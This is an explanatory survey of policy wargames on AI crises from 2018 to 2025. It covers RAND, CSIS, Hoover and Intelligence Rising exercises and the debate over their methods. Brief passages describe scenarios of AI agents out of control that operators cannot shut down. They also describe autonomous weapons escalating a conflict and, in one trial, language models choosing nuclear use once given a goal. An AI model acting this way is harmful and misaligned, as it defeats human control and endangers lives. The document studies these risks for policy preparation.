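# Policy wargames and tabletop exercises on AI crises, 2018–2025

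## What the exercises are and what they were meant to teach

A wargame is a simulation in which people make decisions in a conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Armed forces have used wargames since the nineteenth century, mostly to train officers and test plans, and businesses and disaster agencies later adopted them. Between 2018 and 2025, think tanks, university researchers and government agencies used them to study artificial intelligence. They presented officials, military officers, company staff and academics with invented emergencies: a standoff between nuclear powers whose commanders take advice from software, an untraceable cyberattack, a race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI, and AI agents that spread and can't be shut down. The organisers wanted to find out what people in those positions would do and what they would lack, and to give some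 participants practice.

### How a turn works

In a wargame, people make decisions in a synthetic environment and respond to the consequences. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, takes this official American definition from military planning doctrine. A military exercise differs because it moves real forces and equipment, and computer modelling because it mostly produces numbers.

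A tabletop exercise is a short, discussion-based simulation in which participants respond to a scripted crisis, usually in assigned roles. Sources disagree on whether it is a wargame. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, distinguishes tabletops, in which people talk through a simulated emergency, from games, which usually have two or more teams competing under rules. GAO treats the tabletop as one type of wargame. People in the AI field use the terms just as loosely. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) call their game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, though it has rival teams, budgets and secret moves.

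Play goes in turns, also called moves or rounds. The facilitator, who runs the exercise and leads the discussion, or a subject expert briefs the players on what has happened and what remains unknown. The players ask questions, argue, and commit to a decision, such as a military order, a company's research budget, or a recommendation to a president. Next comes adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result. In a small game the facilitator may simply decide. Larger games often use a "white cell", a group of people who take part only as adjudicators, and some designers use dice or written rules that weigh each side's resources. The organisers announce the new state of the world, often adding a new problem through a written message, a staged telephone call or a video, and the next turn begins. After the exercise, they may compile their notes into an after-action report, which describes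 what the participants discussed and decided.

The amount of adjudication varies enormously between exercises, and it matters more than what an exercise is called. In Intelligence Rising, teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all together, so one team's gamble can wreck another's plan. RAND, a US policy research organisation, used much less adjudication in its "Day After" exercises on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do every intellectual task a human can, though the definition is disputed). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting that advises the US President on national security, and work through two turns of a scenario that RAND has prepared in advance.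 They are told how the crisis has worsened but not whether their advice would have helped, so on a strict reading of the official definition, the format is only partly a wargame.

### Five purposes

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted policy games by purpose in *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020). Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her four types. A *system exploration* game gets experts to lay out how they think a problem works and how it might develop. An *alternative conditions* game puts players in different circumstances and compares their decisions. An *innovation* game looks for options outside current policy, and an *evaluation* game judges players' actions against a standard.

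Most of the AI exercises are system exploration, whatever other aims their organisers had. Evaluation is the hardest of the four categories to apply because it requires agreement on what counts as good performance, and no government has a settled doctrine for dealing with rogue AI agents in its power grid.

Exercises are also meant to train their players. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), the best-known argument for this use, veteran game designers Peter Perla and ED McGrady hold that a good game gives players a "synthetic experience". Players carry responsibility for their decisions, feel some of the stress, and live with the results, as they would not if they only read a plan. Leaders with this experience should cope better with a real emergency, even one that looks little like the game. The evidence offered is a handful of cases with mixed results. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s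 helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, while a FEMA game in July 2004 seems to have done little for the agency's response to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

Training also carries a risk that the other purposes do not. In an essay on games in military education, Bartels warns that players in open-ended roleplays may learn wrong lessons that the experience of play reinforces deeply. She recommends correcting them in a session afterwards. An instructor can do that for a historical battle, but can only guess about AGI. Officials could therefore leave a vivid game about a rogue AI with firm convictions about how such systems behave that nobody can check.

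### Why organisers turned to games for AI

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) recommends games for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe, and AI crises fit both descriptions. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for using them to study AI in nuclear command. Nobody has fought a nuclear war with AI advisers, and the relevant systems are either secret or not yet built. Rautenbach cites the precedent of Proud Prophet, a 1983 US game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

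RAND had a further reason for running its exercises. Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are potentially so large, and so uncertain in their details, that Washington is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy ahead of time. They expect policy to evolve through crises and specific incidents that demand a response. If so, the useful preparation is contingency planning, and putting people through a simulated crisis early can show which plans are missing. RAND therefore uses the exercises to collect information on the issues players were trying to settle, the capabilities they wished they had, and the "playbooks" they thought somebody should already have written.

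This is a reasonable bet, but the exercises cannot test it. Players who start with an attack already under way will naturally give advice about responding to attacks. RAND partly corrects for this in some runs by having the facilitator ask players what could have prevented the crisis.

Each RAND session takes two hours, needs no preparation and seats 10 to 16 people, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. The scenarios are set in a fictional world only 12 to 18 months ahead. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

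### The main exercises

RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and Stanford's Hoover Institution all ran games in which AI was a tool in confrontations between states. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, rehearsed an AI security incident. In the other exercises, advanced AI was the source of the crisis. RAND's exercises of this type include the Robot Insurgency runs and those covered in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a one-day event it organised with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

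| Exercise | Organiser and date | Players | Crisis | Stated aim | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | University researchers in Britain and the US; 43 games, September 2020 to July 2024 | Usually 8–12 a game: students, academics, think tank and AI company staff | States and companies race to build radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | Explore plausible AI futures; raise awareness of catastrophic risks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
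| Day After: Robot Insurgency | RAND; four runs from spring 2025 | 11–14 a run: current and former US officials, analysts | Cyberattack of unknown origin, then AI agents out of control | Identify the judgements, capabilities and plans a US response needs | Smith and colleagues |
| Day After: Two Moonshots | RAND; six runs, published October 2025 | Participants advising the US President | Acute threat to US national or economic security on the way to transformative AI | Prepare US responses to AI and AGI | Predd and colleagues |
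| Day After: Viral Uplift | RAND; ten runs, published April 2026 | 119 in all: senior officials, analysts, subject experts | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus, then a pandemic | Prepare US responses to AI and AGI | Shenk and colleagues |
| AI National Security Scenarios | CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office; one day, spring 2025 | People from government, academia and business | Several national security scenarios involving AI | Think through what AI could mean for national security | CIGI |

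### What a game can show

Dark Winter, a 2001 wargame about a bioterrorist attack, found the US federal government badly prepared for a large health crisis: there were too few vaccines, and the levels of government struggled to act together. RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020) uses it as an example of what games do well, with the caveat that they highlight problems and decision points rather than validate solutions. One run is enough to highlight a problem. If experienced officials look for a plan during the game and none exists, they don't need to play again to know it is missing.

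Bethany Goldblum and Andrew Reddie, who work on nuclear policy and wargaming at Berkeley, complain that designers and players constantly draw unsound conclusions about causes and likelihoods from wargames. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023), they point out that a game played once shows "a" potential future and gives no reason to think it the most likely one. There is also no other outcome to compare it with. If half of all groups would escalate a given crisis whatever tools they had, and one group played it with an AI adviser and another without, there would be a one-in-four chance that only the group with the adviser escalated. Readers of a report on that result could wrongly blame the adviser.

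Goldblum and Reddie propose using controlled experiments to learn whether decision-support algorithms make nuclear crises more dangerous. Researchers would run the same scenario many times, with the algorithm in some games and without it in the rest. They would assign players to the two groups at random, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each group escalates. Goldblum and Reddie had already used this method to study low-yield nuclear weapons. With colleagues from the US national laboratories, they built SIGNAL, a game in which researchers vary the players' arsenals by changing the cards they hold. Results from the game gave some support to the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. The team published the manual and their design decisions so that others could repeat the study or alter it.

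They also distrust the white cell. If the game's designers decide the result of every move, they can steer the outcome, in the worst case towards one that justifies the sponsor's favourite programme.

McGrady takes nearly the opposite view in *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2019), writing that wargames "are about understanding, not knowledge". He describes them as messy, unrepeatable events that yield dirty data, and says the same of wars. He values games because they bring ambition, fear and misunderstanding into a problem that analysts would otherwise treat as a matter of equipment. He places them at the start of a cycle in which, for example, a player thinks of something nobody had considered, analysts work out whether it is feasible, and pilots then try it in a real exercise and discover that they run out of fuel. Some AI tabletops come close to a kind of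 bad game he particularly scorns, the "Bunch of Guys Sitting Around a Table", which he regards as a meeting with a fancy name.

The debate reached the journal *Science* with *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and others, 2018) and continued there in *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019). The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. McGrady accepts that a game can be an experiment if its designers build it painstakingly as one, and Goldblum and Reddie accept that one-off games are useful for exploring a problem. They still disagree about how much is lost by holding conditions constant. Doing so limits what players may do, and players with few options seldom surprise anybody. Goldblum and Reddie admit that SIGNAL's requirements "limited some creativity". Rautenbach answers that chess has strict rules and still allows deep creativity.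 But a chess player knows every legal move, whereas much of the difficulty in a crisis over a rogue AI is working out what the possible moves are.

For AI, this seems to favour running exploratory games first and experiments later, because an experimenter has to know beforehand which feature to vary. The choice is fairly clear when studying AI advice to military commanders, since some can be given the adviser and others not. But when studying loss of control, where operators cannot stop an AI system acting against their wishes, hardly anyone could say yet which of a dozen features matters most, and an experiment on the wrong one would waste expensive participants' time. Bartels gave sponsors similar advice in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), saying that broad questions tend to yield areas for further analysis, while focused questions tend to yield more specific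 hypotheses.

When the same thing happens in dozens of games run without a control group, a single odd group of players can no longer explain it, but a quirk of the rules or a habit of the facilitators still can. Designers also tend to change games between runs, as RAND did in small ways with Robot Insurgency, which makes the runs harder to compare. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) presents the interwar naval games as a model for AI, but those games involved far more than repetition. Bartels attributes the innovations of such series to years of work by a standing team that varied the scenarios, roles and rules and did research between games.

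Experimental wargaming also has critics among its supporters. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, want wargaming to become a science but think it has a long way to go. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate statistics, enough control runs, or a proper account of error. Designers cannot hold human players' backgrounds and moods constant. Games also push people towards action more strongly than reality does, which is a problem for studying escalation.

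League and Dawson's own small trial suggests how much a wargame's result can depend on its design. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and the models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so they cannot be certain that the instruction was the cause, but anyone reading a wargame's escalation rate should ask what goals the designers gave the players.

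Random assignment makes the comparison between two groups in the same game fair, but it does not show how closely either group resembles a real cabinet in a crisis. Rautenbach cites scholars who find that wargames reflect real behaviour better than surveys do, which is plausible, though surveys are a fairly weak standard of comparison. The Hoover Institution, which runs wargames and keeps an archive of them, holds that they do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why a particular outcome came about.

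## Wargames on AI in military crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, describes one wargame in which China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. In an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said her team wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast. In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that actions made the conflict worse although nobody intended them to.

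### Autonomy as a signal

Players could choose how much human control to keep over their systems, and they used these settings to show resolve and commitment. In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) retells a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz that helps explain why this might work. In it, President Kennedy, blockading Cuba in 1962, programs a system to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to get through. If Moscow believes the system will fire without waiting for orders, the threat is more credible, much as a driver in a game of chicken gains an advantage by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But a commander who hands over firing decisions to look determined also gives up the time in which someone might have recognised a mistake.

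The game escalated until people died, although Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much. Wong says the first deaths made it "a different game after that". The machines had escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage. Wong and colleagues also think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If they are right, a state facing an automated opponent could find it harder to signal that it is backing down than to signal resolve.

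They also concluded that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. In a separate set of exercises, described in CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues), some groups similarly wanted to send crewed surveillance aircraft because putting pilots at risk would show determination. One group, which met after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, worried that China would find a drone too easy or too appealing a target, and wanted crewed aircraft in the contested area first. Hersman and colleagues suspect that the recent news influenced this group. That seems likely, and it suggests that players' choices can depend heavily on recent events.

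RAND had no second group play the same crisis with human crews, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the machines. A public game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that RAND's fleets might have ended up shooting even with human crews. AI was not the stated subject of CNAS's *A Deadly Game* (2020), in which experts and an online audience played through a 2030 crisis in the East China Sea to explore ideas about command and information. Chinese troops seize a Japanese island, Japan sends a force to retake it, and American ships come along with orders to support Japan while trying to avoid combat with China. *Slaughter in the East China Sea* (Peck, 2020) reports that the plan soon failed because the Americans could not step in without the two sides firing on each other.

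CNAS seems to have published no wargame centred on AI or autonomous weapons from 2018 to 2025, though the public record is thin. Its closest game was a two-day exercise on the spread of drones, held before this period, which *Game of Drones* (Small Wars Journal, 2016) describes. CNAS has since written a good deal about military AI, including *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), on AI and nuclear weapons. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), its researchers Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend regular tabletop exercises on AI incidents that bring together government, companies and nonprofits.

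In RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board game to compare how remotely operated, autonomous and AI-assisted vehicles would perform in small land battles. Such a game can help an army decide what to buy, but it starts after fighting has begun, so it provides little evidence about how a crisis becomes a battle.

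### Not knowing what the rival has

*Algorithmic Stability* (Jensen, Atalan and Macias, 2024) criticizes claims about "flash wars" for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. To test the fear of AI escalation experimentally, the CSIS Futures Lab ran two tabletop exercises in 2023 with 29 players in total, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

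The players acted for Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The countries were fictional to limit the influence of players' beliefs about China or Russia. Without telling the players, CSIS had scripted all of Purple's moves so that Purple would escalate whatever the players did. Every group therefore faced the same provocations, which made the groups comparable.

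CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, but different intelligence estimates of Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's capability compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple's leaders used it.

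In round one, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure at six levels of severity. Round two began with Purple firing cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In round three, Purple attacked Green directly, hitting its early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. In rounds two and three, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to target: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. They also rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

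| What CSIS compared | Players who knew the rival's AI capability | Players who did not | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools chosen, round one | A mix, with no purely military responses | Much the same | No |
| Severity of responses, round one | 10 choices at the lowest level; 14 (36%) at level three | 4 choices at the lowest level; 23 (60%) at level three | No, across all levels |
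| Target in the rival's network | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, round two | Expected limited conventional retaliation | Same | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, round three | Expected conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Same | No |
| Military response, round three | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still non-nuclear | Yes |

The players' discussions suggest why the last row differs. Players who knew Purple's capability expected its AI to notice weak signals, so in round one they could send small ones, mostly diplomatic messages and intelligence activity, while looking for a way out of the crisis. In round three they saw themselves as signalling to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms. Players who didn't know Purple's capability tended to probe to find out what it could do. When the war widened, they argued for "escalating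 to de-escalate", hitting harder with conventional forces to make up for what they didn't know. Jensen and colleagues see this probing as a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests a rival's AI to reduce its own uncertainty.

Some players also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on outdated data, which might be worse than leaving the system alone. Others wanted to spare the large data centres that process Purple's information, because these often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications, and destroying them could look like an attack on the population.

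The sample is too small to support the reassuring part of these results. If ignorance of a rival's AI doubled the share of officials who choose a forceful response, from 30% to 60%, a standard statistical test with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss the effect more often than not. Smaller effects would be even harder to detect. A finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with anything from no effect to quite a large one.

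Group discussion weakens the evidence further. One persuasive player can change several others' minds, so responses from 29 people who have talked to each other provide less information than 29 independent responses. The signalling figures also treat each player's three choices as separate observations, so the 10 against 4 at the lowest level could come from a few players who prefer quiet diplomacy.

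The same problems apply to the one significant result. CSIS reports six main comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one came out significant at the usual 5% threshold. The result on stronger strikes fits what the players said and deserves another experiment, but it is not strong enough to base nuclear posture on.

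### Why RAND and CSIS reached different conclusions

RAND's game suggested that AI and autonomous systems can make a crisis run out of control. Jensen and colleagues write that "AI/ML [machine learning] does not pose risks on its own." The two studies tested different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

In RAND's game, machines acted so fast that people lost track of events. In the CSIS game, Purple followed a script, Green's players talked before deciding, and only what they had read about Purple's software varied. Machine speed could not cause escalation because no machine acted in the game. The CSIS experiment did not directly test any of the main ways Horowitz (2026) lists in which AI might upset the stability between nuclear powers, including miscalculation by machines, AI-induced accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare, and machines bypassing the points at which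 humans would normally stop an escalation.

CSIS also had no group whose rival lacked AI. Both groups knew that Purple had some, so the experiment can compare known AI capabilities with unknown ones but can't show whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for further games with other levels of AI, including none. Their claim that AI poses no risks on its own goes well beyond what they tested.

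RAND's conclusion has a different weakness. No fleets like these existed in 2020, so the people running the game had to decide how the machines behaved. The game's designers could therefore have steered the result, a risk that Goldblum and Reddie warn about.

The remaining disagreement is about what leaders would delegate. Jensen and colleagues think no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, but RAND's players handed over enough to lose control. If leaders in a real crisis behaved like the CSIS players, the dangers RAND found would be much smaller. Even a leader who keeps control of the large decisions, however, might let a ship defend itself automatically.

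### Whether officials would switch the weapon on

The Hoover Institution put this narrower choice to officials and experts. Its game ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 214 participants in 48 teams, with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia.

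*U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (Hoover Institution, 2023), the players' briefing, describes a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, and China has rehearsed an invasion. Chinese maritime militia boats are swerving close to an American carrier group, while Chinese fighters repeatedly lock their missile systems onto its ships and then release them. The militia fires light weapons at a US helicopter but hurts no one. The crews are overworked, and the commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that has never been used in a crisis. The system links all the group's defences, tells friend from foe and chooses targets. It can leave the decision to fire to a human or make it alone, and combat effectiveness rises by 25–30% when it decides alone.

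Each team plays the deputy cabinet officials who must advise the President. The President's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China. The teams can choose orders ranging from firing on nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs, and decide whether the AI may pick targets, fire, or neither.

Hoover randomly varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. Some teams heard that the weapon had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, others 95–99%. Some heard that the crew had only basic training on it, others that the crew had trained thoroughly in realistic conditions. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices.

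This result is strange because a system that misjudges up to three threats in ten is much riskier to switch on than one that misjudges one in a hundred. One explanation is that most teams would not let any machine fire by itself, so its accuracy hardly mattered. A version Keating played in autumn 2025 gives this some support. Teams advised China's president about a Chinese system with 95% accuracy, and all of them kept a human in the loop however badly the crisis went. A more worrying explanation is that officials under pressure pay little attention to error rates and would give a poor system the same orders as a good one. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

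Hoover's sample is more useful than CSIS's because it contains 48 separate conversations. But splitting the teams in half leaves about 24 in each group, which may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

In the second turn, the President has switched the system on, regardless of the team's advice. After three days, a destroyer in the AI-run defence network fires on militia boats, causing significant Chinese casualties. The teams learn that the weapon did not perform as intended. Hoover then varies China's reaction. In one version, intelligence reports that Xi Jinping thinks the time is right to take Taiwan, and Beijing declares the seas around it internal waters and moves to control the island's airspace. In the other, China condemns the United States and announces live-fire exercises but calls for calm, and its boats withdraw from the carrier group.

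This difference did affect the teams' responses. Officials reacted to what they thought China wanted, which suggests that the aftermath of an AI accident may depend more on the politics around it than on the technology. Hoover scripted the accident, and teams that had argued for caution got the same one as teams that had argued for full autonomy, so the game can't show how likely such an accident is.

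Of the teams that took aggressive options in the first turn, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of teams that started with de-escalatory options. Lamparth and colleagues use a broad and admittedly subjective definition of aggression, which includes gathering foreign intelligence, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either percentage alone.

The 2024 paper remains the main published source for the human results, but it reports only whether each of the three treatments had an effect. Its main purpose was to compare the experts with language models playing the same game, and the models differed from the experts on about a quarter to more than half of the 21 possible actions. Keating's article describes the later run from a player's perspective and gives no new statistics. A breakdown of how many teams chose each firing order at each level of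 weapon accuracy would make the effect of accuracy much clearer.

The American players in Hoover's wargame knew that the shooting was a mistake. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on an unofficial US–China dialogue in which participants role-played a scenario with two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, where one country's weapon kills a pilot from the other because of a faulty algorithm. They quickly recognised that, with relations so tense, nobody would believe either side's claim that the killing was accidental. Hoover's scenario largely leaves out this problem, because its teams decide what America does next without having to convince Chinese officials that the shooting was a mistake.

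### Taking advice from a machine

AI could influence a nuclear crisis as an adviser, even if it controlled no weapons. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe three RAND workshops from 2017 at which experts on AI and nuclear security disagreed considerably about AI advisers. Some wanted only humans to make strategic nuclear decisions, and others thought this unrealistic. A good adviser could reduce human error, but many experts feared that an enemy could hack it, poison its training data or feed it misleading inputs. The workshops were discussions rather than games, and nobody had to decide whether to use such a system.

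In 2019, CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues held eight exercises with a total of nearly 150 people, ranging from students of nuclear policy to former senior officials. The players faced either a Chinese challenge over Taiwan or a North Korean attack on South Korea. A technology team proposed ways to gather intelligence, such as drones, small satellites, cyber espionage and an AI tool for analysing data. A policy team playing senior officials questioned the proposals and voted on each one.

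The policy teams approved the AI tool five times out of six in the China scenario and three out of three in the Korean one. They were much warier of drones, probably because drones, unlike data-analysis software, can cross a border. They approved drones in 31 of 50 votes, always with limits on where they could fly. The policy teams mainly feared provoking a nuclear-armed opponent, and their caution repeatedly surprised the technology teams, who thought mostly about the information to be gained. For the AI tool, the policy teams required testing before the crisis began and high confidence among operators before deployment. They also said the United States should share the results with allies but not the methods. Hersman and colleagues did not design the series to produce statistics, and with so few votes, different players could easily have changed the tallies.

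The Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, studied AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. The most pronounced finding in its *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) was how much participants discounted information from AI tools. During the tabletop exercise, players had more confidence in human advice than in advice from machines. The study also supported a concern from the RAND workshops that the possibility of an attacker having poisoned the data can leave leaders unsure what to believe, and that they may then freeze or escalate by accident.

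Distrust of this kind offers some protection against bad advice, but officials who ignore a false alarm from a machine may also ignore a correct warning. To learn whether this distrust does more good than harm, an exercise would have to give players both good and bad advice from the same system and see whether they could tell them apart.

The institute returned to the subject in April 2025 with more than 60 officials, technical experts and people from civil society. One scenario, published in *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), describes a world in which AI errors have nearly caused nuclear disasters over Ukraine and Taiwan. The shock has led most nuclear powers to agree on common rules. The designers set the near-misses as a premise, like the accident in Hoover's game. Rautenbach counts this among structured exercises that can produce useful ideas but are not experiments.

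Officials' attitudes to AI advice may also have changed since these exercises. Keating notes that the top American general in South Korea has told reporters he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. The players who voted on an AI analysis tool in 2019 had probably never used anything like ChatGPT.

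## Repeated roleplays of a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising simulates the race to build advanced AI, whereas players in the military wargames decided how far to rely on AI that states already had. Its players act as the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and a game usually continues until somebody builds radically transformative AI. Three people ran 43 games over four years, so they can describe patterns across games as well as individual outcomes.

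### From three players to a rulebook

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), roleplayed the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, notes that this first roleplay "did not end well". Avin developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, at first with hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people. Players chose their own roles, and the designers encouraged them to be realistic but not timid, saying that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a Chinese city planned for Mars, and an AGI that insiders gave a 25% to 75% chance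 of being safe.

Patterns are hard to find in stories like that. In late summer 2019 the team spent five days in Oxford building a structured version with eight roles: the president and defence chief of each country, and the chief executive and head of AI at Tencent and Alphabet. Earlier games had suggested that players without an AI laboratory, or the power to regulate one, seldom changed the outcome. When the pandemic came, the designers moved the game online, began testing that version in April 2020 and simplified the technology rules.

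The team resumed in-person games in 2022. Gruetzemacher says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that online players lose interest or answer emails. A full game takes four to five hours, and the team's attempts to make it much shorter have failed.

### A turn and the final roll

Each turn represents two years. The teams, usually two states and two companies, negotiate with each other and then commit to their moves. Each team gets two "policy actions", which can be almost anything from a treaty offer to a naval blockade. A government that uses one to win an election has only one left.

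Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", which shows what must be invented before what. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI. New products along the way bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which get worse unless somebody acts on them.

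Teams can keep their policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves them privately. The facilitator settles contested actions by weighing the teams' budgets and their "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and often by rolling dice. If the American government and Microsoft try to hack a secret Tencent project, for instance, stronger cyber power helps them but doesn't guarantee success. An American election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator also decides it with dice, taking into account the economy, unrest and foreign interference. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls as concerns accumulate or the superpowers clash.

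The last roll determines whether the transformative AI is safe. Several teams often reach this point in the final turn. Each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to produce a bad ending, so the chance of a good one is the product of the teams' individual chances:

P(good ending) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the rules. If one team deploys a system with an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80%. If three teams do so, it falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To bring it back to 80%, each system would need about a 93% chance of being safe. A race in the game therefore lowers the chance of a good ending in two ways, because it leaves less time for safety research and produces more systems that all have to be safe.

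The multiplication assumes that the systems fail independently, but real companies might use the same safety methods and miss the same problems. If the systems always all worked or all failed, the chance would stay at 80% however many teams deployed. The rule also ignores the possibility that a safe AI could contain an unsafe one.

### Forty-three games, seventeen written records

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover the 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is widespread. The others were arranged by existing groups, including university courses, student societies, think tanks, two insurance companies and, in four cases, AI companies. No government is listed as a client. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training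 to do so.

The evidence comes mostly from the three facilitators' memories. They filled in a record form for only 17 games, describing the plot and rating how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, featured. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any of the games, gave the facilitators their old forms to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then wrote separate answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept recurring in play, and how running the games had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the facilitators grouped the answers.

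This structured elicitation stops the most talkative person from setting the agenda, but it can't recover what nobody wrote down. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons for years, and they accept that their recollections are not independent. They mostly report frequencies in phrases such as "most games" and "a large minority". Publishing the theme ratings for the 17 recorded games would give readers firmer evidence, although facilitators may have been more likely to write up memorable games.

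### What kept happening

Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. One bloc would lead in AI research and the other in cyber power, and a successful hack late in the game could wipe out a lead a team had spent hours building. The facilitators came to see building up cyber power as more destabilising than building up conventional forces, possibly because teams could hide it.

The teams usually split along national lines. Players for the Chinese government and Tencent spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, without being told to. American companies generally sided with the US government, but they wanted favours in return and acted without its knowledge much more often.

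Governments were slow, and some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to radically transformative AI. Stability had typically dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. When the two states finally negotiated, they usually ran out of time. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party with a large research programme broke it.

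In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Most of these attacks were cyber operations, but some players sent troops, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave whoever was left a reason to deploy hastily. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories. This set Western companies back, but chip supply disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

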